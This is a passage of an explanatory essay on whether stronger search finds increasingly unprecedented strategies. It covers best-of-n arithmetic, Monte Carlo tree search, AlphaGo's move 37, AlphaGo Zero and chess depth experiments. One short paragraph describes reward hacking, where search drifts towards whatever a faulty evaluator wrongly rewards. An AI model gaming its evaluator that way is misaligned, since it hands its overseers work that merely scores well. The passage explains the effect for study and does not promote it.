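# Whether stronger search finds increasingly unprecedented strategies and designs

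## What search is, and what counts as unprecedented

In computer science, search means generating many candidate actions or designs, scoring them, and keeping the best. A chess program searches over moves. An evolutionary algorithm searches over designs by randomly changing the current ones and discarding the failures. A language model that writes a thousand attempts at a proof, with a proof checker to pick out the valid ones, is also searching. All these kinds of programs have produced results that surprised experts. The usual example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol.

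It is less clear what happens to such surprises as search gets stronger. They might become more common, which would make experience with today's systems a poor guide to what the next ones will do, or they might run out as the best answers are found. There is a short, sound argument for each outcome, and a lot depends on which one applies to a given problem and how far the search has already progressed.

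### Search, evaluator and prior

A Scrabble player with seven letter tiles and a half-filled board thinks of some words that would fit, works out how many points each would earn, and plays the best one. These words are the candidates, and the *evaluator* is whatever scores them, here the dictionary and the points table. The *prior* is the probability each option has before the search starts. "Table" comes to mind at once, while "qi", a Chinese word for life force that earns eleven points for two tiles, occurs only to people who have seen it before.

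Search programs have the same parts. The evaluator may be the rules of a game, a proof checker, a simulator, a set of tests, or a model trained to predict which outputs people will rate highly (a learned reward). The prior often comes from human examples, such as records of expert games.

The Scrabble player can get stronger by considering fifty words instead of five, by looking further ahead to check what the opponent could do with the squares each word opens up, or by practising for a few thousand games so that the good words come to mind first. *Search power* covers the number of candidates, the depth of lookahead, and the amount of training by trial and error. Adding candidates leaves the prior and the evaluator unchanged. Lookahead improves the evaluator, because a word's score now reflects its consequences. Training changes the prior, which greatly affects how far a search can go.

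### Four meanings of "unprecedented"

People use the word for at least four properties, and a claim about one of them is often no evidence for another.

- An option is *unrecorded* if no earlier record contains it.
- It is *improbable* if a model of what people do gives it a low probability.
- It is *surprising* if the experts present did not expect it.
- It is *untested* if it falls outside the conditions in which anyone has checked the evaluator, or the system's own competence.

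A move can be unrecorded without being novel in other senses. Late in a Scrabble game, the board holds perhaps twenty words in an arrangement that has almost certainly never occurred before. If a player adds an S to "cat", no archive contains that move in that position. Yet any model of Scrabble players would predict the move, nobody at the table would be surprised by it, and "cats" is in the dictionary. In any rich domain, nearly everything is unrecorded after a few steps, so this is the easiest kind of novelty to claim.

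The other properties can also occur alone. Opening a chess game by pushing the king's knight's pawn two squares is improbable, but databases hold plenty of games that began that way and every expert knows the idea. If a world champion plays a typical beginner's move, commentators are surprised, although the move is probable under a model of all chess players. If a company has checked its Scrabble app only in English, and a user switches to Welsh, where "ll" is a single tile, nobody knows whether the app will correctly score even one of the most common words in the language.

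Two of the properties, improbability and surprise, have to be measured against a standard, and the standard can be faulty. Improbability is always relative to some model. The blog post *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes a model that gives every legal chess move a probability, based on the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves and a few parameters for the player's skill. An expanded version fitted the data far more sharply but also gave near-zero probability to some moves that people had in fact played. Those figures came from a defect in the model and were not evidence of human originality. For surprise, Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) suggest comparing how useful people judge an idea to be before and after anyone tries it. This is better than relying on commentators' expressions of surprise, but someone has to record the earlier judgement in time, and people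 rarely do.

### Why stronger search should find stranger things

Suppose a weak search covers ten Scrabble words and a strong search covers the same ten plus ninety more. If both use the same evaluator, the strong search's choice scores at least as high as the weak one's. If the two choices differ and there are no ties, the strong search must have chosen one of the ninety words that the weak search didn't cover. Similarly, if the ten words stand for every option that human experts would seriously consider, a search that also covers other options can choose one that those experts would not have seriously considered.

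The argument shows only that this can happen, and how often it does depends on the prior. If the hundred words came up in random order, there would be a 90% chance that the best was among the extra ninety. If good words tend to come up first, as they do for an experienced player, the chance is much lower. The argument also assumes that the larger set contains the smaller one. A program that skips options any human would look at may play differently from humans without playing better.

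Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, developed a related idea in two blog posts from October 2008. *Expected Creative Surprises* argues that one can predict a strong player's success without predicting the player's moves. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through an unfamiliar city. You cannot guess any of the turns, but you are confident of arriving.

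Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of ideas about AI, describes a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An observer playing against Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its possible next moves. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the forecast of who will win is different. If Deep Blue plays a move that the observer had put at two per cent, the observer should expect to do worse than before, because Deep Blue's search scored that move above every alternative, including the observer's favourite. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it did so by chance, and the observer, who had good reason to rate the move low, should expect to win sooner. Improbable moves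 are easy to generate, but they are worth something only when a good evaluator has picked them.

If you could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as Deep Blue, so a weaker player must fail to predict some of them. This doesn't establish how many. A player who foresees thirty-nine moves out of forty may still lose every game. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* goes further, claiming that as a chess program gets stronger, people become surer of the result and less sure of its next move. That may well be true over some range, but it is an empirical claim and needs measurements to support it.

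A surprising result does not prove that the search behind it was strong. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a system less competent than a human can still be unpredictable if it searches a part of the space that humans handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour can be viewed this way.

The other 2008 post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, turns the idea into a number based on the fraction of all possible outcomes that the searcher prefers at least as much as the one it achieved. Optimization power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits, and each additional bit halves the fraction. The fraction depends on the baseline chosen to represent no optimization, so the measure, like improbability, is always relative to a prior.

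Readers of the post objected that this number leaves out how many trials the searcher needed. One commenter later distinguished power, the effect visible in the world, from effort, the resources the search uses. Search power, as defined above, is a measure of effort in this sense. The relevant quantity for novelty is how much improbability a given amount of effort produces, which can be calculated exactly for the simplest kind of search.

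### The arithmetic of taking the best of many

The simplest kind of search draws n candidates at random from a fixed prior, scores them all, and keeps the best. We assume for now that no two candidates tie.

If you try n candidates and then n more, the best overall is equally likely to be in either batch, so the chance that doubling the effort produces a new best is one half. This holds whether n is ten or ten million.

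The same symmetry gives the expected number of times a search finds a new best answer. The second candidate beats the first with probability 1/2, the third beats both of its predecessors with probability 1/3, and the k-th is a new record with probability 1/k. The expected number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58 (ln is the natural logarithm). That is 9.8 for 10,000 candidates and, according to the mathematics magazine Plus, only 14.39 for a million.

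*Best Student Ever!* illustrates these counter-intuitive numbers with the literary critic Harold Bloom, who habitually wrote "best student I ever had" in his recommendation letters. If he taught 100 students a year for 64 years, he could have written it truthfully about nine of them, provided he wrote each letter before a better student came along. A simulation of 100,000 such careers averaged 9.35 record students per career. Records are concentrated at the start, so in a search through 10,000 candidates, half of the expected records come in the first 75.

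So the best answer keeps changing, but less and less often. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as there are no ties. The size of each improvement depends on the distribution. If the scores follow a normal curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, according to the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. For ten billion, the figure is about 6.4. If the distribution has a heavier tail, with rare candidates that are far better than the rest, the gains shrink more slowly or may even grow.

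A better-scoring answer is not necessarily a stranger one. The natural measure of strangeness is *KL divergence*, which expresses in bits or nats how far one probability distribution has moved from another (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It is the average, over the search's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the search makes each output than the prior did.

We can calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n selection from the prior by ordering every possible output by quality on a line from 0 to 1. The outputs are spaced so that a single draw from the prior is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws tends to land near 1, and it is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single draw to land near position u. The logarithm of that ratio is ln n + (n−1)·ln u. Under best-of-n, ln u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n. At n = 10,000 this is 8.2 nats, or 11.8 bits,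 so a typical winner is roughly 3,700 times as likely to come from the search as from a single draw.

| Candidates | Expected records | Best score, in standard deviations above the mean (normal scores) | KL divergence from the prior, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 nats (2.0 bits) |
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 nats (5.2 bits) |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 8.2 nats (11.8 bits) |

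Earlier papers on language models treated the formula as exact. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, so the formula needs the words "at most". The bound is close only when the search seldom draws the same output twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) contains a different proof of the same bound.

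Distance from the prior grows with the logarithm of search effort. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 moves the search as far as going from 100 to 1,000 did, but takes ten times the effort. Yudkowsky gives the example that nobody will get a play of Shakespeare's quality by shuffling letters a trillion times.

Averaging over the prior's outputs instead of the search's reverses the comparison, and the bound becomes n − 1 − ln n, which is nearly 10,000 nats for 10,000 candidates. As the number of candidates grows, selection eliminates ordinary answers much faster than it produces extraordinary ones.

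The logarithmic law applies to blind sampling from a fixed prior, which is not how strong programs work. A program could instead draw ten candidates, keep the best, do this many times, and then be trained until its first guesses are as good as those winners. If the copying were perfect, two rounds of this procedure would give the quality of a best-of-100 search, and four rounds that of a best-of-10,000 search, while each answer still took only ten draws. Distance from the original prior would then grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Real training copies imperfectly and requires computation of its own, but Beirami and colleagues list several groups that have trained language models to imitate best-of-n output. A logarithmic slowdown in sampling is therefore very weak evidence about what a further round of training will do.

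The arithmetic is also the same whether or not the evaluator is good. A search with a faulty evaluator moves just as far from the prior, towards whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards. Engineers call the result reward hacking.

### When the space runs out

Everything above assumes that there is always a better candidate left to find, which isn't true in tic-tac-toe. As Yudkowsky observes, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, and no amount of computing will produce a startling new way to play. The Arbital entry on Vingean uncertainty acknowledges this limit for any domain that is simple and closed enough.

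The KL divergence and the number of records both level off when candidates can tie. In the smallest example from Beirami and colleagues, there are two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The search soon returns the good one nearly every time, and the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many candidates the search draws. With L equally likely outputs, the divergence levels off once the number of candidates reaches roughly L. With ten equally likely outputs, the search sets 2.9 records on average, the last when it finds the best output.

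Chess and Go are also finite, as is the set of computer programs of any given length. The finite-space reply is therefore always right eventually, and what matters is how soon. That depends on *headroom*, the gap between the best known solution and the best possible one. While headroom is large, a search behaves as though the space were endless and the larger-set argument applies, but improvement stops once no headroom is left.

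Search can find new solutions without finding better ones. A problem may have thousands of equally good best answers, and a search that has reached the optimum can keep finding unrecorded ones for years. Designs can also stop surprising people long before there is no room left for improvement, because people learn. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the eleventh century, who would not recognise it as a way to cool a house. The same sketch would surprise nobody today because air conditioners are now familiar.

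Divergence can level off before a search has found the best output. Another example from Beirami and colleagues has five possible outputs, and the best has a probability of one in ten thousand. With hundreds of candidates, the divergence stays at about 1.4 nats because the search keeps returning the best of the four common outputs. At around 10,000 candidates, the rare output begins to appear and the divergence climbs towards 9.2 nats. Someone who stopped at 500 candidates would see a flat curve and could wrongly conclude that the search had exhausted the space.

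Judging whether a case counts for or against rising novelty requires three facts. The first is what was varied. A new version of a program usually combines more training, deeper lookahead and a different design, and then nobody can say which of them produced the strange move. The second is which of the four kinds of novelty was measured, since a count of unrecorded moves and the astonishment of experts are evidence for different things. The third is how much room for improvement was left. This is usually the hardest to find out, because establishing the best possible answer takes a proof or an exhaustive search, and nobody has either for Go on the full-sized board.

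## Go: move 37 and the programs that followed

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay in place unless the opponent surrounds and captures them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The board has about 10^170 possible configurations, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, so a program cannot follow every line of play to its end. It needs a prior to pick a few moves worth examining and an evaluator to judge the positions they lead to.

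In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. The best-known moves of the match are one by AlphaGo in game 2 and one by Lee in game 4.

### Move 37

On 10 March AlphaGo played Black. The 37th move of the game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it down towards the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the edge, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth. Pressing an opponent along the fourth line concedes much more territory at the edge than pressing along the third, and professionals in 2016 thought it was too much to give up.

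*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from people who were there. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead developers, recalled that some players thought the person placing stones for it had made a mistake, because teachers tell children to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. In DeepMind's London office, Lucas Baker, who was explaining the game to colleagues, paused, then spent some time trying to work out the reason for the move. A contributor to the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* recalls that Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, said he had never seen a human play such a move, and then called it beautiful. Lee took more than 12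 minutes to reply, according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), and resigned after 211 moves.

AlphaGo had left normal practice well before move 37. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), written on the day of the game, points to move 15, a small probing move that professionals usually save for much later and never play before extending along the bottom edge. AlphaGo made that extension at move 29, and the shoulder hit at move 37 then tied the earlier stones together and gained about ten points of territory. Move 37 therefore looked strange partly because a human game would have been unlikely to reach that position.

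After the match, Google reported that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The figure almost certainly comes from AlphaGo's prior. According to Google's blog post *AlphaGo*, the network behind that prior learned from 30 million moves by human experts and could predict the next human move 57% of the time. Some retellings mistakenly give the figure as AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning with the move. AlphaGo picked moves for their chance of winning, so it would have rejected one that won so rarely. The Google DeepMind page makes this mistake easier by giving the number as the chance of the move "being used", with no mention of a human.

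One in 10,000 is also less extreme than it sounds. A player early in a game has more than 300 legal moves. If 200 of them had a probability of one in 10,000 each, people would play such a move on 2% of turns, or about four times in a game of 200 moves. Most of these would be mistakes that nobody remembers. Move 37 was different because a strong evaluator had picked it, which is also the difference between Deep Blue and its random imitator in the thought experiment.

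In game 4 AlphaGo held a strong position until Lee played move 78, to which Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 chance as move 37. Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, recorded in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, his running log of the match, that AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move. Lee won after 180 moves. So a person with only human search power can also find a winning move that the model of human play gives almost no chance.

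Surprise was also a poor guide to what AlphaGo was doing. In game 5, Redmond thought its move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4, but AlphaGo won. In game 2, commentators thought move 167 was a plain blunder. AlphaGo's evaluator considered only the probability of winning, not the margin, so AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty. Professionals use the margin to judge who is ahead, so a move that gives up points to make a win safer looks wrong to them. Any program with this kind of evaluator can surprise people in this way, however little it searches.

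### How lookahead can choose a move that the prior rejects

AlphaGo used *Monte Carlo tree search*, a form of lookahead that runs most of its simulations on moves that look promising. The program kept three numbers for each possible move. P is the prior. N is the number of simulations that have tried the move. Q is the average evaluation of the positions those simulations reached, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

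Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. It does the same for the opponent's reply, for the answer to that reply, and so on, until it arrives at a position it has not examined before. The program evaluates the new position and then goes back along the path, adding one to each N and updating each Q. When the time is up, it plays the move with the most simulations. (A simulation in the 2016 program also played a fast game to the end from the new position and mixed the result into the evaluation. Later versions dropped this.)

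U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

U = c × P × √(total simulations) / (1 + N)

Here c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A move with a high prior starts with a large bonus, so the search tries it early. Each trial of a move raises its N and shrinks its bonus, while the growing total slowly raises the bonus of every other move.

Suppose two moves look equally good (they have the same Q), but their priors are 0.4 and 0.0001. The first simulations all go to the likely move. The terms c and √(total simulations) are the same for both moves and cancel, leaving 0.4/(1 + N) for the likely move and 0.0001 for the untried one. The untried move scores higher once 1 + N exceeds 0.4/0.0001, or 4,000, so the search first tries it after about 4,000 simulations. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, ran that many in about a second.

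The program plays the move with the most simulations, so trying the improbable move once is not enough. If that move turns out to be clearly better and stays better as the search continues, nearly all further simulations go to it, and it overtakes the likely move after another 4,000 or so. In this example, a search of 3,000 simulations never tries the better move, one of 6,000 tries it but still plays the likely move, and one of 10,000 plays the better move.

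The assumption that both moves look equally good matters a lot. AlphaGo Zero gave an untried move a Q of 0, the value of an even game. If c is 1 and the likely move has a Q of 0.1, the improbable move's bonus needs about a million simulations to close the gap. If the likely move has a Q of −0.1, the search tries the improbable one after about 15. Under this rule, a program that is comfortably ahead seldom examines improbable moves, while one that is behind examines them almost at once.

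When moves are evaluated as equally good, ten times as many simulations let the search reach moves that are ten times less probable. Forty thousand simulations reach moves with a prior probability of one in 100,000, and 400,000 reach one in a million. Blind sampling scales the same way, since it needs about 10,000 draws on average to produce a one-in-10,000 option. Unlike blind sampling, lookahead can stop exploring the likely moves once their evaluations fall below those of other moves.

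The rule also applies to the opponent's moves in the search tree, which plausibly explains game 4. The program runs few or no simulations of a reply with a prior of one in 10,000, so it can allow that reply without having examined the consequences. People have since beaten far stronger Go programs with strategies that rarely appear in those programs' training games.

### How later programs rate move 37

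The rule shows how lookahead could have found move 37 despite its tiny prior, but it is harder to establish that this is what happened. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasoned that the move must have had a very high evaluation to make up for that prior. AlphaGo evaluated positions by playing fast games to the end and by using a network trained on games against itself to predict the winner. The high value probably came from the network, because the fast games used a model of human moves. The network's training involved a lot of randomness, so a second AlphaGo with the same design and the same human games might never have tried such moves in training and so never have learned their value. Bailey also thought the search might have failed to sample the move at all.

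KataGo, an open-source Go program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, needs little search to consider move 37. Its main developer, an expert amateur player, wrote in *What was so great about Move 37* that a recent KataGo network gives the move a prior of about 25%. Even if another move had a prior of 40% and an equal evaluation, Monte Carlo tree search would try move 37 on the second simulation. The developer concludes that the move is an intuitive option for the network, which does not depend on deep search to find it. The position has no sharp tactics to calculate, and the possible continuations are fairly obvious. The difficulty lies in judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful 50 or 100 moves later.

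KataGo's prior cannot show how AlphaGo found move 37 in 2016, because AlphaGo's prior came from human games and gave the move a low probability. It does show that training by self-play can put a move among the first candidates, even if a program with a different prior would need thousands of simulations to find it.

Move 37's reputation for strength has held up less well than its reputation for strangeness. Silver said the move ended up winning the game, and Google DeepMind's page describes it as pivotal. KataGo's developer reports that the evaluation of the position hardly changes over that move and the two or three around it, and that both players had other options about as good. Another contributor to the discussion found that KataGo rates the move highly but not first, and that Lee's much-praised reply was the best available. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) found that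 KataGo would have played one other exchange of moves first and then the same shoulder hit. These findings are compatible because small differences in search or program version can reorder moves of nearly equal value.

Move 37 has become shorthand for AI strategies that are brilliant and beyond human reach. The paper introducing MONA, a method for training AI systems, uses it as an example. The move was improbable, very good, and surprising to nearly everyone, but according to KataGo, AlphaGo could have played a more ordinary move and kept about the same chance of winning.

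KataGo's developer thinks that most of the odd moves of modern programs are of this kind, slightly better on average than what a professional would choose. The network already gives many of them a decent prior, because it has generalised from an enormous number of self-play games. Lookahead then mostly rules out the moves that fail tactically. If this is right, the roles in the worked example are reversed, with the prior supplying the strange moves and the search removing the bad ones. Deeper lookahead could then make a program's play less odd. The developer adds that sharp tactical calculation is still the programs' weakest point, and that professionals occasionally outdo them at it.

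### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind tested what happens without a human prior in the program that followed, AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules, started from random play, and learned entirely from games against itself, a method called *self-play*.

A single neural network supplies both the prior and the evaluation. At each position in a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations and records how they were spread over the possible moves. This spread is usually a better guide to good play than the prior. Training then moves the network's prior closer to the spread and its evaluation closer to the game's result. The improved network makes the search stronger in the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats. Because each round builds the results of search into the prior, the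 program can keep moving away from its starting point without running a longer search.

This loop could get stuck. If a good move has a prior of 0.0001, 1,600 simulations will usually not reach it, and the network will keep giving it a low prior. Silver and colleagues therefore added random noise to the priors of the moves in the current position, with a weight of one quarter. The noise tends to be concentrated on a few moves. If a tenth of it lands on a move with a prior of 0.0001, that prior rises to about 0.025, and in the worked example the search would reach the move after about a dozen simulations instead of 4,000. Most moves boosted this way are bad and the search soon drops them, but a good one can get enough simulations to affect the network's training.

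AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, the two programs played 100 games under the time limits of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero won all of them, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips while the older program used 48.

Silver and colleagues also recorded which corner sequences, known as *joseki*, the program used as it trained. Human players have refined these sequences over centuries. AlphaGo Zero discovered five common ones during the three days and then abandoned some of them. Ten hours in, the corner move it played most often was a weak one. At 47 hours it most often played a three-three invasion, a stone placed under an enemy corner stone where the third lines cross, in a form that professionals also use. Later it switched to a variation that no professional had known.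 It mastered ladders, long zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early.

The program thus learned ideas that human players already had before moving on to others. To measure how far it had moved from human play, Silver and colleagues checked how often its network's top choice, without any lookahead, matched the move a professional had made in recorded games. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on human games, and they also measured how well each network predicted the winner.

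| Network | Top choice matched the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, after 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught network was worse than the human-trained network at predicting professionals' moves but better at judging who was winning. Given the same kind of lookahead, it also played better, beating the human-trained network within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

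The table supports a more modest conclusion. The network given human examples was trained to predict human moves, so it is unsurprising that it did better at this, and the gap is only about five percentage points. With hundreds of legal moves to choose from, a program that had never seen a human game ranked the professional's actual move first about half the time, which means that much of what self-play discovered was already known to people. Counting matches is also a coarse measure, because it doesn't show how improbable the other half of the program's choices were.

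The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the idea that stronger search plays increasingly unusual moves. The second AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, was stronger than the first but agreed with professionals slightly more often. Silver and colleagues changed both the network size and the training length, so it is unclear which change raised the figure. A larger network may be better at finding clearly correct moves, which professionals also find.

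Silver and colleagues varied lookahead separately, but measured only its effect on strength. They used Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with five seconds of thinking time per move. The same network without lookahead, playing its top choice, was rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 rating of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui in 2015 using lookahead and 176 graphics chips. The comparison with professional moves covered only networks without lookahead, so it cannot show whether lookahead also made the program's play stranger.

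It is not known how far the best Go programs are from perfect play. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games, by 89 games to 11, so a program that had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals was still some way from the limit. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which is worth roughly one extra move at the start. According to Lantz's *Go Lives*, Shin lost the first game and won the other two. This small sample suggests that the gap between the best human and a leading program is now about the size of that handicap. The gap between the program and perfect play could be smaller or larger.

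### Professionals after AlphaGo

Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) described how, by October 2017, professionals were copying AlphaGo's openings, including its frequent three-three invasions. Their results were not yet clearly better, perhaps because they did not know how to follow up the moves.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the change with 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. To judge the quality of each move, they used KataGo to compare the chance of winning after the professional's move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. To measure novelty, they found the first move that made a game's sequence different from every earlier game in the collection. They considered only the first 60 moves, and their *Novelty Index* is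 60 minus the number of the novel move, so it is higher when players leave known sequences sooner. A game whose novel move is the tenth scores 50.

The index tends to fall over time because, as the archive grows, a game has to go on for longer before it differs from all the others. It fell for decades, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. The quality of play, which had barely improved in 66 years, rose at the same time.

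Professionals' novel moves also got better. Before 2016 they scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which cut the gap to about 0.09, so the average novel move is still no better than the average familiar one.

Shin and colleagues considered whether professionals were only memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved as well. Play also improved in moves 21 to 50, where the position is nearly always new to both players, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Novelty also rose among moves that KataGo would not have chosen. Together these results make pure copying unlikely, although players may have absorbed a general sense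 of the kinds of moves the programs favour and applied it themselves.

The study compares the years before and after 2016 and has no comparison group of professionals who had no exposure to the new programs, so it cannot separate the effect of AlphaGo's example from that of training every day with a program that points out mistakes. KataGo's developer suspects that the daily feedback matters more. The study also measures quality of play with a program from the same family as the ones the players learned from, so a professional who learned to play moves that KataGo overrates would score as having improved.

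The same data show that an unrecorded position means little in Go. More than half of the games departed from the record before move 10, and 99% of openings were new by move 21. Two professionals playing conventional moves would almost certainly have reached an unrecorded position by move 37.

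## Chess: what deeper search changes

The AlphaGo programs differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to say what caused any particular change in their play. Chess allows cleaner experiments, because a researcher can keep the position and evaluator fixed, let the program look five turns ahead, then six, then seven, and record which move it chooses each time.

Programmers measure lookahead in *plies*. One ply is one turn by one player, so a White move and Black's reply make two. Strong programs use *iterative deepening*. They search one ply deep and pick a move, then start again at two plies, then three, until time runs out. The repetition adds less work than it seems to, because each pass shows which moves to try first in the next, and good ordering saves a lot of work. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and the next move it tries allows a reply that wins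 its queen. It can reject that move without checking the opponent's other replies. This shortcut, *alpha-beta pruning*, always gives the same result as checking every reply.

Modern programs also take shortcuts that can change the result. Stockfish, the dominant chess program for most of the past decade, searches promising lines more deeply than unpromising ones. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that a reported depth of 14 therefore does not mean the program has examined every 14-ply line. Move ordering directs the search toward promising moves, much as AlphaGo's prior does. The program searches a sacrifice that looks bad at first only shallowly, so it may need a greater reported depth to find that the sacrifice works.

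Lookahead also differs from drawing more samples because it adds no new candidates. A chess program compares every legal first move, usually thirty or so, at every depth, and searching deeper only changes the moves' scores. Doubling the number of blind samples gives a one-half chance of a new best answer, but that figure does not apply to deeper search. Only an experiment can show how often searching deeper changes the program's choice.

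### How often the preferred move changes

In 1997, Hyatt and Newborn used Hyatt's program Crafty to search a few hundred positions deeply. Heinz (1999) describes repeating the experiment with his own program, DarkThought. He removed duplicates from the earlier test set, searched the remaining 343 positions to 14 plies, and recorded the preferred move at each depth. For both programs, an extra ply between depths 11 and 14 still changed the preferred move in about 16% of searches on average. The only hint of a slowdown was at DarkThought's last ply, where the rate dropped to 13.7%.

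Many of these changes returned the program to a move it had already preferred at a shallower depth. Programs often flip between two nearly equal moves depending on whether the depth is odd or even, because at an odd depth the side choosing also makes the last move in each line, which makes its position look better than it is. Heinz's *Experimental Results* therefore counts a best move as "fresh" only if no shallower search had chosen it. At every depth, 30–50% of the changes were fresh. Together, the two figures imply that each extra ply beyond the tenth led the program to a move it had never preferred before in roughly 5–8% of positions.

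Heinz's *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions* gives counts at each search depth for 106 positions from the seventh and fourteenth moves of real games. From depth 2 to depth 14, DarkThought made 204 fresh choices, meaning moves it had not preferred at any shallower depth. More than half of them (108) came at depths 2 to 4, and only 23 came at depths 11 to 14. Counting its choice at depth 1, the program preferred about three different moves per position on average, out of about thirty legal ones. A fresh move is new only to the program, and may be one that any grandmaster would have played immediately.

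Fourteen plies were too few to show whether the changes would eventually stop. Steenhuisen (2005) used Crafty again, searching to 20 plies on positions from the earlier experiments and to 18 plies on 4,500 opening positions. The chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, meaning that each ply multiplied it by the same factor, and it fell faster in positions closer to the end of the game. If the chance were 16% and fell by a tenth with every further ply, the program would change its choice only 1.6 more times on average, however deep it searched. The computation needed also grows exponentially with depth, so the chance falls much more slowly with computation than with depth. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the chance by the same proportion, but never to zero.

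Guid and Bratko (2007) ran the chess programs Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. How quickly the returns from deeper search diminished depended on how good the position was for the player to move, on the quality of the program's evaluator and, to a lesser extent, on the phase of the game and the number of pieces left.

A chess program that searched one ply deeper than its opponent scored about 80% of the points, and for years this advantage appeared not to shrink as both programs searched deeper, although it did in Othello and checkers. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) argued that chess has diminishing returns too, but that programs searching up to nine plies made so many errors that the effect was hidden. As long as the shallower program blunders often, the deeper one can use its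 extra ply to exploit the mistakes.

In recent experiments, deeper search still brings steady gains in strength to programs well below the top level. Alsakka (2026) varied only the number of Monte Carlo tree search simulations run with a small, fixed neural network. The network alone was rated 2,448. With 800 simulations it reached 2,734, and each further doubling added about 55 points, enough to score about 58% against the weaker version, with no sign of levelling off at 12,800 simulations. These ratings measure only strength, which can rise because a program makes fewer ordinary mistakes, so they don't show whether deeper search found new strategies.

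Deeper search can also make surprising results disappear. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) used Stockfish 17.1 to evaluate the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 arrangements. At depth 10, a few arrangements seemed to give one side a large advantage, but none of the top three was still in the top three at depth 20 or beyond. At depth 30, the highest evaluation was +0.81, an advantage for White of less than a pawn, and it belonged to an arrangement that had not stood out in the shallow search. The average over all the arrangements hardly changed with depth. The extremes were unreliable because picking the highest of 960 imperfect scores tends to select positions that the engine has overrated. The same bias affects any search that keeps the best of many candidates, so the most striking results of a shallow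 search deserve the most suspicion.

### Whether deeper search plays less like people

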